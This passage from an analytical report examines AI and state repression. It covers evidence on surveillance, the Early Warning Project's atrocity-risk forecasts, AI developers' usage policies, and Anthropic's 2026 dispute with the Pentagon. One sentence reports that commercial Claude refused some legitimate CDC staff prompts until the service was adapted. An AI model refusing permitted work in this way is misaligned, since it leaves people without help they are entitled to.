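Comparing regions within one war keeps the regime the same, which a comparison between countries could not do. But the government chose where to cut the internet, and Gohdes describes this control as a strategic part of a larger campaign. An army may cut a city's connection before shelling it, in which case the shutdown would accompany the untargeted killing without causing it. The records could also mislead, because fewer details get out during a shutdown and the targeted killing of an activist may be mistaken for a death from the shelling.

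The share of killings that are targeted can rise without an increase in total killings. *Repression in the Digital Age* (2023), Gohdes's later book, links shutdowns with larger-scale and more indiscriminate repression. It also finds that internet access supported targeted violence in parts of society that the state previously could not reach, so some of the victims may have been people whom a less informed government would have missed.

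### Does authoritarian AI have built-in limits?

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI can make repression cheaper, faster and more precise, at least in the short run, but they doubt that a government can use it to predict and prevent opposition on a large scale.

Anastasopoulos and Lian begin with the fact that a program that scores people for risk needs a cut-off to decide whom to flag. Setting it involves the same trade-off as in face recognition, here between flagging harmless people and missing opponents. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue, correctly, that more data will not remove it. But better data can make it less severe by reducing both kinds of error at once. The dilemma also matters only to a government that wants to avoid punishing harmless people.

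Rare threats make the problem worse. Suppose that 100 people in a city of one million are planning a protest, and a program catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 will be right. This is a serious obstacle for police who are looking for plotters, but it matters much less in persecution, where they are often looking for members of a group. Many people in Xinjiang, for example, are Uyghur, and officials already know who they are.

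The data are also often poor, like the loosely applied "terrorist" labels that Yang criticised in Xinjiang. Citizens also adapt, with masks, coded language and private chats. Some evidence supports this. The gap in arrests that Xu found had closed by 2017, and Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect fades as they get used to it. But a movement that speaks in code will find it harder to recruit, and software can still use people's contacts and movements when they keep their opinions to themselves.

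Officials distort the information too. Beijing judges them on stability, so they have reason to block petitions and manipulate the figures. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) describes an argument made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that AI could help rulers by monitoring subordinates or replacing them. For example, it could flag a change in an official's spending without relying on an informant with their own interests. But closer monitoring doesn't help if the ruler measures the wrong thing. The IJOP scored officers by tasks completed, which gave them little reason to dismiss a weak flag.

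In the final step, punishing too many harmless people provokes a backlash. The government then relaxes its controls and tightens them again at the next sensitive moment, a cycle that Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash". Their example is China's zero-covid policy. After nearly three years of strict controls, nationwide protests broke out in November 2022, and on 7 December the government lifted many of the restrictions. The University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, a summary of the article, adds that the monitoring systems had flagged enormous numbers of people as potential risks.

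This is the weakest step in the argument. Lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods, whether or not software had judged each resident correctly, so the protests provide little evidence about prediction errors. Lockdowns also affected the Han majority, and a small minority has much less power to make the government back down. Mass detention in Xinjiang went on for years. Xu's later work also supports the opposite conclusion, that digital surveillance can expand without much resistance because people hardly notice it.

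A better-supported limit is that people still have to make the arrests. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who carry out orders can shirk or disobey. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that control in China still depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. Software could name 10,000 suspects overnight, but a state could detain them only if it had enough loyal officers, as China did in Xinjiang.

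### Cheaper, more selective, or simply more?

| Study | Lower cost per person? | More selective? | More in total? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu, China | Not measured | Not measured directly | Yes, more known political prisoners |
| Beraja and colleagues, China | Indirect evidence: less police hiring | Not measured | Not measured, but fewer protests |
| Gohdes, Syria | Not measured | Yes, as a correlation | No: repression was larger during shutdowns |

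AI plausibly lowers the cost of repression, but nobody has measured the cost per person. Police forces that bought face recognition hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. Xu found that security budgets rose even though the central government paid for most of the Golden Shield system. These findings could both be true if watching each person became cheaper but the police watched more people or made more arrests. The labour savings in Anthropic's cases also suggest lower costs.

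The evidence on selectivity is mixed. Xu calls the extra arrests targeted, and most of the prisoners in the database were held for offences such as speech and association, but the study does not count mistaken arrests. Xu also cites more direct evidence from Venezuela. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and circulated their names through the bureaucracy in a simple program called Maisanta. The listed voters' earnings then fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. In Xinjiang, by contrast, the police knew a great deal about each resident and still detained people en masse, so better information allows a government to be selective but doesn't lead it to choose to be.

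Xu's study is the best evidence that surveillance increases total repression. It finds a modest increase of about 63 known prisoners a year, whereas the camps held up to a million people. The comparison is rough because the database misses many cases, but it suggests that political decisions affect the scale of repression far more than equipment does.

No published study appears to have measured the effect of language models on any of the three. The data in all three studies predate ChatGPT, and more recent work relies mostly on arguments about what the technology can do. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation in Washington, argues that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and expose corruption.

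Xu's theory gives some reason to expect language models to increase arrests. If police make few arrests because they don't know who their opponents are, a model that infers beliefs from posts and messages should lead to more. To test this, researchers would need to know which police offices adopted language models and when. Purchasing records might show this for models that police install on their own machines. But when an officer uses a commercial account under a false name, probably only the company that runs the model has a record.

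## Estimating where atrocities are likely

A company that offers a language model around the world cannot examine every customer equally closely. It could look most closely at customers in countries where atrocities are most likely, if there is a way to identify those countries. Researchers have studied this question mainly to help governments, and they use two approaches. Risk assessment ranks countries by traits that change slowly, such as regime type and past atrocities. Early warning tracks signs that can change quickly, sometimes called triggers, according to *Risk assessment and early warning systems*.

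The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, has published an annual ranking of atrocity risk since 2014.

### What the ranking forecasts

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) ranks countries by their risk of mass killing. It counts a mass killing when armed groups (soldiers, rebels or militias) deliberately kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians in their own country within a year because of the victims' membership in a particular group.

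The project does not forecast genocide, because there have been too few genocides to train a statistical model on. Mass killing covers nearly everything that most observers would call genocide, plus many other episodes, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains. The museum accepts that no definition is the only right one. But without a precise one, nobody could build the model or score its forecasts, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?*

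The definition excludes killing across borders, such as Russia's killing of civilians in Ukraine and the civilian deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas. The project says this exclusion reflects what it can forecast reliably and is not a moral judgement. The ranking also covers only the risk of new mass killings, not those already under way. Myanmar had three ongoing mass killings at the end of 2023, and its score of 10.1 percent for 2024–25 was the chance of another one, with new perpetrators or new victims.

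### How the model works

The model compares countries today with countries that were a year or two away from a mass killing. It uses more than 30 measures, including population, infant mortality, battle deaths, coup attempts, freedom of religion and the share of people who face discrimination. The project uses only public data that cover nearly every country and go back to at least 1960, which rules out some promising measures, such as dangerous speech.

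The method is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of a new mass killing within two years, each x is one of the measures, and each b is its weight. If the right-hand side is −2.51, p is 7.5 percent. Increasing the right-hand side by 1 raises p to about 18 percent.

The computer picks the weights that best fit past mass killings, with a penalty for large weights. This technique, called elastic-net regularization, sets the weights of unhelpful measures to zero. Without the penalty, a model with 30 measures and only a few dozen mass killings to learn from could easily give weight to coincidences. The Early Warning Project's *Methodology* lists factors that raise the estimate, including a large population, past mass killing, high infant mortality, a coup attempt in the last five years, and civil liberties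 that differ between regions.

The factors that the model uses to predict atrocities may not cause them. For example, countries that have not accepted a certain UN protocol on civil and political rights are at higher risk in the model, but persuading a government to sign the protocol would not necessarily save anyone.

The project used to forecast one year ahead and switched to two in 2017. The longer window gives governments more time to act, and mass killings are easier to forecast over two years because they are a little less rare. However, the ranking appears late. Most of the data come out within a few months of the end of the year they describe, but the 2025–26 edition, which uses data from 2024, came out in December 2025, when almost half of its window had passed.

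### The 2025–26 results

As of early December 2026, the latest edition of the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* ranks Myanmar, Chad, Sudan, India and Burkina Faso highest. The project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* classifies the top 30 countries as high risk and calls the results a starting point for further analysis.

India's estimated risk of a new mass killing by the end of 2026 is 7.5 percent, the Indian news site The Wire reported. If the model is well calibrated, about 3 in 40 countries with that score will have a new mass killing within the two years. Clarion India's *India Faces High Risk of Large-scale Violence, Warns US Holocaust Museum* gave the figure as 75 percent, ten times too high. India's rank partly reflects its large population, which raises the estimate. India was fifth in the Early Warning Project's previous list.

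Some countries' ranks change much more than that, and not always because of events there. South Sudan jumped from 86th to 18th in the 2024–25 edition although its data had barely changed. The Early Warning Project attributed this to minor changes in the model. A year later South Sudan was out of the top 30 again. Burkina Faso rose from 29th to 6th, partly because the project had only just recorded a mass killing that began there in 2019. A company that applied stricter rules to the top 30 countries would have tightened them for South Sudanese customers and loosened them a year later, with little or no change in South Sudan to justify the tightening.

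### How accurate it has been

The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* applies the project's 2020 model to each year from 1994, as if the project had existed then. The 30 countries ranked at highest risk included 21 of the 33 where a new mass killing followed, or 64 percent. In three of the 12 misses, including Syria in 2011, the model had too little data to make any forecast. These published results date from 2020, and the project has promised an update.

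If you pick one case at random from before a mass killing and one from a quieter time, the model gives the first a higher score in about 85 percent of such pairs. That is a good result for such a rare event, but when the analysts counted every score of 4 percent or more as a warning, they found about 20 false alarms for each mass killing.

There is much less evidence on how the forecasts performed in real time. The analysts counted only three new mass killings between 2015 and 2020, and the project had listed the country in advance for two of them. The project has since recorded more, including the one in Burkina Faso, the Myanmar army's killing of suspected opponents from 2021, and attacks in Darfur from 2023. A new analysis could therefore test the real-time forecasts against more cases.

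A list of countries at risk can be useful even if most of the countries on it have no new mass killing. Suppose that 3 of 168 countries have a new mass killing in two years, and that a list of 30 countries includes 2 of them. Three new mass killings is a realistic number because the model's average two-year risk of 1.6 percent implies between two and three.

| | New mass killing | None | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
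| On the list | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Not on the list | 1 | 137 | 138 |
| Total | 3 | 165 | 168 |

Two thirds of the mass killings occur in the 30 listed countries, but 28 of those countries have none. The chance of a mass killing is 6.7 percent in a listed country, about nine times the 0.7 percent chance in an unlisted one.

The forecast is accurate enough to help a company decide where to spend its time. A team that can study only 30 countries would cover two of the three mass killings by using the list, compared with about one in six by choosing at random. It could then take steps that harm no one if the forecast is wrong, such as hiring people who read the local languages, asking regional experts which groups are in danger, and learning which ministries and contractors work for the security services.

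The list does not justify treating a country as if a mass killing were coming, because any one country on it will probably not have one. The other 138 countries are not safe either, since one of the three mass killings happens there. The list also contains no information about individual customers. Even in a country where soldiers are killing civilians, most people who use a language model are doing homework or writing code. Cutting off all 30 countries would be far out of proportion, especially since they include India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people.

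### Checklists and short-term warnings

The UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes, published in 2014 by the UN's office for genocide prevention, is a checklist for studying one country in depth. The United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 2016 from the Secretary-General* (2016), which sent the text to the General Assembly and the Security Council, presents it as a guide to assessing the risk of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The framework has 14 risk factors, each with a list of indicators. Eight apply to all three crimes, and the other six each apply to only one. Under "capacity to commit atrocity crimes", for example, an analyst looks at personnel, weapons, training, money and habits of obedience.

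An analyst can use the Framework to weigh things that no global dataset contains, such as a new law or a general's speech. It also covers crimes against humanity, which include persecution, so it applies where nobody has been killed. One indicator is discriminatory security procedures against part of the population, which would include the checkpoints in both Xinjiang and Hebron. However, the Framework doesn't produce a probability. Two analysts can disagree about the same country, and nobody can calculate a hit rate like the Early Warning Project's.

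In an interview with the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2026), Chaloka Beyani, the UN special adviser on genocide prevention, said his office collects such information from across the UN and sends warnings to the Secretary-General and, through the Secretary-General, to the Security Council. The office has no mandate to decide whether something is genocide.

Neither tool predicts timing well. The Early Warning Project found that its model tends to identify periods of about five years in which the risk is unusually high, because the conditions it measures change slowly. For more precise timing, people rely on experts. The Lemkin Institute, an American genocide-prevention group, publishes several grades of alert, and its *Genocide Prevention* page lists alerts for Sudan in December 2025, Lebanon in April 2026 and Ethiopia in May.

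Ethiopia shows how differently the two approaches can assess the same country. In December 2025 the Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Trouble Has Horns to Hold* (2025) warned that the north was again on the brink of conflict, with a high risk of renewed mass atrocities. That month Ethiopia fell from 7th to 13th in the statistical ranking. The two assessments do not really contradict each other, because the model used data from 2024 and did not try to forecast a return of the earlier killing. But a company that read only the ranking would have thought Ethiopia was getting safer.

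The Early Warning Project also once had experts compare countries in pairs and say which was more likely to have a mass killing, and it used crowd forecasting alongside its model, according to the British innovation foundation Nesta. A separate system, VIEWS, forecasts deaths in armed conflict. Håvard Hegre, a VIEWS researcher, told PRIO that the results are "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties", since diplomacy or outside intervention can change what happens.

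AI may make short-term warning cheaper. *When AI Fuels Atrocities*, an article in the American online law journal Just Security, suggests using generative AI to search social media, news and satellite images for signs such as rising hate speech. This could help most in places that few analysts follow. But the article gives no error rates, and a system that checks thousands of towns every day would produce many false alarms.

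Perpetrators could also use the same software. Another article in the series, Just Security's *Early Warning in Atrocity Scenarios Must Account for the Effects of Technology*, reports that analysts have tracked the "mood" of specific groups and predicted identity-based protests with remarkable accuracy. The laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing wants to do something similar with Uyghur and Tibetan posts. Human rights monitors could use such a forecast to warn people, but police could also use it to arrest them before the protest.

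### Surveillance as a warning sign

States now use surveillance to find their victims, but the UN Framework hardly mentions it. *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes*, a 2022 Stimson Center paper by D'Alessandra and Gildea, examines six of the 14 risk factors in detail. They found that the factor on perpetrators' capacity does not mention the ability to track and target victims. They think the core motives, such as ideology and grievance, are probably unchanged, although technology could affect motives by creating or worsening inequalities between groups. Technology can also make the crimes easier to carry out.

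They and the second Just Security article would mostly widen existing indicators instead of starting again:

| Part of the Framework | What they would add | Who proposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity to commit atrocities | Ability to track and target victims, and investment in surveillance | D’Alessandra and Gildea |
| Companies that help sustain perpetrators | Companies that share users' data with the authorities | Just Security |
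| A stronger security apparatus | Whether safeguards exist before and after a system is installed | D’Alessandra and Gildea |
| Strict control of communication channels | Use of those channels for mass surveillance | Just Security |
| Discriminatory security procedures | Biased software in areas such as health and housing, even if the bias is unintended | D’Alessandra and Gildea |
| Use of significant public or private resources | Spending on AI surveillance, phone-cracking tools and spyware | D’Alessandra and Gildea |

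The Just Security article also proposes a new indicator for places where people need a technology to get basic goods and services but no law protects their data. Drivers in Xinjiang who had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol were in that position.

These are sensible additions to a checklist. Police in Xinjiang posted procurement notices for the platform from August 2016, before most outsiders knew about the camps, so an analyst tracking surveillance spending could have found them. But neither paper tests whether the proposed indicators predict atrocities. Many governments buy cameras and spyware and never commit atrocities, and D'Alessandra and Gildea warn against treating lawful AI surveillance as an atrocity threat. Beraja and colleagues also found that police in China buy more face recognition after unrest, so the purchases may only show where unrest has already happened.

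The absence of safeguards probably indicates the risk of atrocities better than the technology itself does. In Mali, the most alarming detail about the interception platform was that its builder removed the requirement to cite a court order. The Just Security article similarly argues that dismantling the rules on technology may indicate risk at least as well as the technology does.

Adding surveillance to the statistical model would be harder. The Early Warning Project needs data for almost every country going back to 1960, and face recognition and spyware are too recent to have such a record. A model trained only on recent years would have very few mass killings to learn from. For now, surveillance indicators are therefore more useful for studying one country than for ranking 168.

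### Warnings that nobody acts on

The Early Warning Project ranked Sudan second in December 2024 and had ranked it in the top ten for several years. It had also recorded that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army, had been carrying out a mass killing in Darfur since 2023. In October 2025 the RSF massacred civilians in El Fasher, a Darfur city it had besieged. Akinwotu (2026) reports in *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II* that the massacres raised deliberate violence against civilians in Africa to its highest level since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. A year later tens of thousands of people were still missing and the RSF still held the city, according to GZERO Media's *One year since the El Fasher massacre* (2026).

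The score for Sudan measured the risk of a separate, new mass killing, so El Fasher was not strictly a successful forecast. But the danger was known. The Early Warning Project says this was also true for the Rohingya, South Sudan and Ethiopia, where warnings did not lead to enough early action.

One reason is that officials spend their time on crises that have already started. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Lawmakers Host Annual Launch of Early Warning Report on Capitol Hill* quotes Frances Brown, a former White House official, as saying that "Urgent issues always crowd out important issues". A museum researcher said at the launch that the countries at the top of the ranking are rarely surprising, and that the ranking is more useful for the next tier, which then included Angola and Tanzania.

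States also lack the will to act, which a better forecasting model would not fix. *The Atrocity Crimes Review* (2026), by the Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes, a group of lawyers and parliamentarians in London, blames powerful states that disregard international law or actively deny it.

Some governments have tried to specify in advance how warnings should inform decisions. The US Global Fragility Act of 2019 requires the president to choose priority countries partly by their place on recognised lists, including this ranking. The United Nations (2026) sets out ways to make prevention part of public policy in calm periods as well as in crises, in a report on the responsibility to protect, the principle that states must shield people from atrocity crimes.

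It is also hard to show that prevention has worked. If a government acts on a warning and no killing follows, the case counts as a false alarm. Some of the 20 false alarms for every mass killing may be such cases, though surely not most.

A model developer has an easier task than a foreign ministry because it can change its own service without a Security Council vote. But it can fail in the same way if it subscribes to a ranking and never decides how to respond to a high rank. It would have to decide this in advance, including who reviews a country when its situation worsens and what that person may do.

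### From killing to persecution

The bigger problem for a developer is that the ranking forecasts large-scale killing, and persecution can be severe with few deaths, as when a state jails people for their religion or bars women from work. Venezuela ranked only 81st in the 2024–25 edition, although UN investigators had found reasonable grounds in 2020 to believe its government had committed crimes against humanity. The Early Warning Project explains that the abuses there had not included large-scale killing, and that the low score came mainly from Venezuela's location in the Americas. A count of deaths would also miss the harm the Maisanta list did to Hugo Chávez's opponents.

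The countries whose surveillance is best documented are scattered through the ranking and beyond it:

| Country | Rank, 2025–26 | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Myanmar | 1 | UN investigators found persecution of the Rohingya |
| Iran | 15 | UN investigators found gender persecution |
| Mali | 17 | A consultant used Claude to build a national interception platform |
| Russia | 22 | Police used face recognition against protesters |
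| China | 27 | The UN human rights office found possible crimes against humanity |
| Israel | Not in top 30 | Soldiers scan Palestinians' faces at checkpoints in Hebron |
| United States | Not in top 30 | A court found that officials had targeted non-citizens for their opinions |

Five of the seven are in the top 30, so the ranking has some value, but the order is no guide. China, which held up to a million people in camps, ranks 23 places below India. The project lists Xinjiang among the regions where its data may not reflect conditions, because the government keeps observers out. A state that hides its persecution well could therefore look safer than it is.

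The ranking also covers where people die, but a developer needs to know who is behind an account. For example, state-aligned Chinese users of Claude looked for informants in Syria and for Uyghur events in Turkey, and a high rank for either country would not help a developer identify them.

Forecasting a different outcome gives a different list of countries. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Top 10 Democracies at Risk of Electoral Violence 2025-2026* (2025) includes the United States, with a 74 percent chance of electoral violence but a less than 2 percent chance of severe violence. Neither list is wrong, but a company's choice between them determines which governments it will worry about.

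A ranking of countries by their risk of persecution should in one way be easier to build than one for mass killing, because persecution is more common and a model would have more cases to learn from. But it would be harder to decide when a case begins. The project counts a mass killing as starting when the deaths can reach 1,000 in a year. Persecution often builds up gradually, and recognising it means judging motive and context. Researchers would have to make those judgements by hand for thousands of country-years, and governments would dispute many of the results.

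### Stricter checks for some countries?

A developer could put countries into tiers and check customers in the highest-risk tier more strictly, for example by asking them to prove who they are, questioning government bodies about their plans, or having staff review more of their accounts. Businesses already sort countries into risk tiers. EIFO, Denmark's export credit agency, uses a model that puts Sudan, Chad, Myanmar, Ethiopia and Mali among the regimes at highest risk of instability, and all five are also in the Early Warning Project's top 20. But EIFO is concerned with whether borrowers will repay, and a stable government can persecute a minority while still repaying its debts.

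The argument for tiers is that the same tool does more damage in some places than in others. For example, a file on a dissident is more dangerous where the police can detain people without a judge. The published misuse cases give this argument some support. Anthropic's surveillance cases involved users from China, Iran and Mali, which are all in the top 30, even though that list covers less than a fifth of the world's countries. However, the cases also involved the United Arab Emirates and a vendor that appears to be Israeli-Singaporean, and none of those three countries is on the list. The published cases are also not a representative sample.

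However, identity checks would fall mostly on the people they are meant to protect. For every security officer in Iran or Myanmar who uses a language model, there are probably thousands of students, journalists and shopkeepers who do. A dissident may have good reason to use a VPN and refuse to show an identity card, while an intelligence officer can supply real or forged papers or work through a contractor abroad. The checks can also create a new danger, because the state could demand or steal company records that link someone's passport to their questions about protest law. Harmless records can also become dangerous when they change hands, as the Dutch population register did when the German occupiers took control of it.

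Tiers based on this ranking would also leave out powerful states. The United States and Israel are not in the top 30, and the project does not count killings across borders, which strong armies often carry out. An American developer would have an extra reason to accept this omission, since it would never have to scrutinize its own government.

These objections are strong enough to rule out identity checks or bans for everyone in a listed country. They are much weaker against using the ranking to decide where the company's own staff should do more research, because that research places no burden on the public. The company should also use findings of persecution by UN investigators, which are much better evidence than a statistical score but usually come after the harm has begun.

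It makes more sense to choose whom to check by type of customer than by country. Police forces, intelligence services and the contractors who build systems for them are the most able to turn a list of names into arrests, and they are far fewer than ordinary users. A developer could require all of them, in every country, to explain what they want the model for, and use the country's record to decide how much evidence to ask for. Some would hide who they are, so the developer would still have to look for them among its ordinary customers.

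## Writing the rule on what a model must refuse

Before a developer asks police forces to explain their plans, it has to decide what it will not allow. Developers write this down in two kinds of document. A usage policy is part of the contract with customers, who can lose their accounts if they break it. A model specification describes how the model should behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it, with mixed success.

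### Rules for customers and rules for the model

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, under terms that banned the mass surveillance of Americans. That ban was purely contractual, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the ban. By contrast, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, and it refused some of their prompts until Anthropic and its partners adapted the service to the agency's work.

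A customer can also avoid one company's policy by getting the same model from another. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reports that the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud while OpenAI's terms still banned military use. Microsoft had a licence for the technology, and its service was not subject to OpenAI's policies.

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists "persecution or mass surveillance" among the severe harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate, but the company's usage policies do not use the word "persecution". This red line is in the Model Spec's overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers. The direct instructions to the model come later, and OpenAI ranks them by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from businesses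 that build on the model, instructions from users, and defaults that context alone can change.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the preamble helps settle unclear cases. But the company does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because that would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model asked to list a minority's leaders therefore has to rely mostly on narrower rules, such as those on privacy. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to the red lines.

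Anthropic's equivalent, the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It asks Claude not to help anyone gain or keep power illegitimately, and to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or a free press can hold the powerful to account, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution also has a short list of absolute prohibitions. One forbids helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, but none specifically addresses surveillance of a minority.

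### What the usage policies forbid

The most detailed current rules are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November. Customers may not collect or profile people's private information without their authorization. They may "never" build face-recognition databases without consent, use biometric data to identify people in public in real time, or classify individuals by their behaviour or traits, which includes inferring sensitive attributes. They also may not use a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

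National security, law enforcement and intelligence bodies need OpenAI's approval before they use its services for such work. OpenAI may also exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions". The most important question the policy leaves open is whether those restrictions include the "never" list.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bars customers from using agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) to track people without notice or consent, or to build profiles based on protected attributes. In 2024 the company added bans on inferring race or religion from biometric data and on censoring content for governments, according to *Updating our Usage Policy*.

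Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* reports that some of these rules had caused problems for the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* later simplified the wording on law enforcement without changing what it allowed. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to agree on different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the safeguards adequate.

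The other developers' published rules are mostly shorter. The table gives the main provisions as of the dates shown:

| Developer and document | Main provision | Room for governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 | No profiling or inferring of sensitive attributes | Approval for security bodies, case-by-case exceptions |
| Anthropic, usage policy and guidance on agents | No tracking without notice or consent, no profiles by protected attribute | Tailored contracts |
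| Google, generative AI policy, December 2024 | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent | General exception for substantial public benefit |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI rules, May 2024 | No face recognition for US police departments | The ban does not cover other countries' police, except for live use on mobile cameras |
| Meta, Llama 4 policy, April 2025 | No inferring of sensitive information without a legal right to do so | Allows US security agencies despite a ban on military use |
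| xAI, acceptable use policy, January 2025 | Users must obey the law and respect privacy | Separate product for the US government |
| DeepSeek, early model licence | No use that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group | Bans military use |

Until February 2025, Google's AI principles ruled out surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. Since January 2025, DeepSeek has released its main models under a standard open licence that does not limit their use, which has largely removed its restrictions for people who download them.

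A Chinese developer that serves the public must also follow the state's 2023 rules on generative AI. These forbid ethnic discrimination but also content that undermines national unity, a phrase close to the wording of the Ethnic Unity Law.

Many of these policies depend on consent or legality. Consent is a poor test for police work, because detectives don't ask suspects for permission to investigate them, and for the work of human rights groups, because prisoners cannot easily give them consent. Legality is a worse test, since Meta's wording would allow a ministry to infer people's religion wherever the law gives it that right.

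### Four requests

The wording of the rule affects which customers can get help, as four examples show. A police force wants help finding a named man wanted for murder. A ministry wants a list of a religious minority's community leaders. A human rights group wants help documenting the arrests of the same leaders. A software company wants code for a general tool that joins records from different databases. A good rule should let the police, the human rights group and the company get help, and make it very hard for the ministry to get its list.

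A developer can ban an activity, a purpose, a type of customer or an effect:

| Request | Activity: no tracking or profiling | Purpose: nothing meant to persecute | Customer: no security bodies without approval | Effect: nothing that leads to persecution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police, murder suspect | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked until approved | Allowed |
| Ministry, list of leaders | Blocked | Allowed if it gives an innocent reason | Allowed unless it is a security ministry | Depends on what it does with the list |
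| Human rights group, arrests | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Company, record-joining tool | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless it works for the police | Depends on who buys it |

None of the four works alone. A ban on activities is the easiest for a model to apply, because the activity is visible in the request. But the human rights group and the ministry need almost the same spreadsheet of names, faith and home towns, so a ban on making it can block both. OpenAI's policy, read literally, has this problem, because the group would be collecting sensitive information about prisoners who have not authorized it.

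A ban on purposes comes closest to the legal definition of persecution, which also depends on why someone acts. But it relies on customers to state their purpose. The ministry could claim that it wants to invite the leaders to a consultation, and that might be true. The ban still catches the many users who carelessly reveal a prohibited purpose. One of OpenAI's users, for example, openly asked for a system to give warnings about Uyghur travellers.

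A ban on certain customers helps only if the developer knows who its customers are. The consultant behind the Malian interception platform might not have counted as a security body, and a culture ministry would not.

A ban on effects covers harm that the customer did not mention or did not intend, but it requires the model to predict what a ministry will do next year. It is more useful as a ground for closing an account once arrests have begun.

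A workable rule would start with the activity and use the other three to decide the exceptions. It could forbid helping anyone to identify, locate or rank people by ethnicity, religion or politics for a body that can punish them. The police could get help through an approved account if they name the suspect and the offence. The ministry could get the public addresses of registered organisations, or help announcing an open meeting, but not a list of individuals, their homes and their relatives.

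The human rights group is harder to accommodate, because a security officer could pretend to work for it. The rule could limit the damage by letting the model organise records of past arrests but not find people who are still free. The group could still do most of its work, and an impostor would get little that the state does not already have.

The model could give the company its code, as long as the company's contract requires it to pass the ban on to its customers. A model should become more suspicious if the company asks for an ethnicity field or wants to remove a check for a court order, as the consultant in Mali did.

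### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over two such clauses ended up in court. Anthropic had an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In late 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". The company agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put wording similar to "for all lawful uses" into every AI contract.

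Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the department that AI makes new kinds of domestic surveillance possible and that current law does not deal with them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. For example, US agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing from data brokers, often without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a file on almost anyone. *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (Dorf on Law, 2026) asks why a contract limited to lawful uses would need a clause against mass surveillance if such surveillance is already unlawful. The clause matters because some of what people would call mass surveillance may be lawful.

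Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted.

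On the day of the deadline, President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the department and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused the company of wanting to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it.

One department official complained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its red lines, but only if the department called for permission in real time, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

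### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI claims the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies. That was a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, because Anthropic could not enforce its limits.

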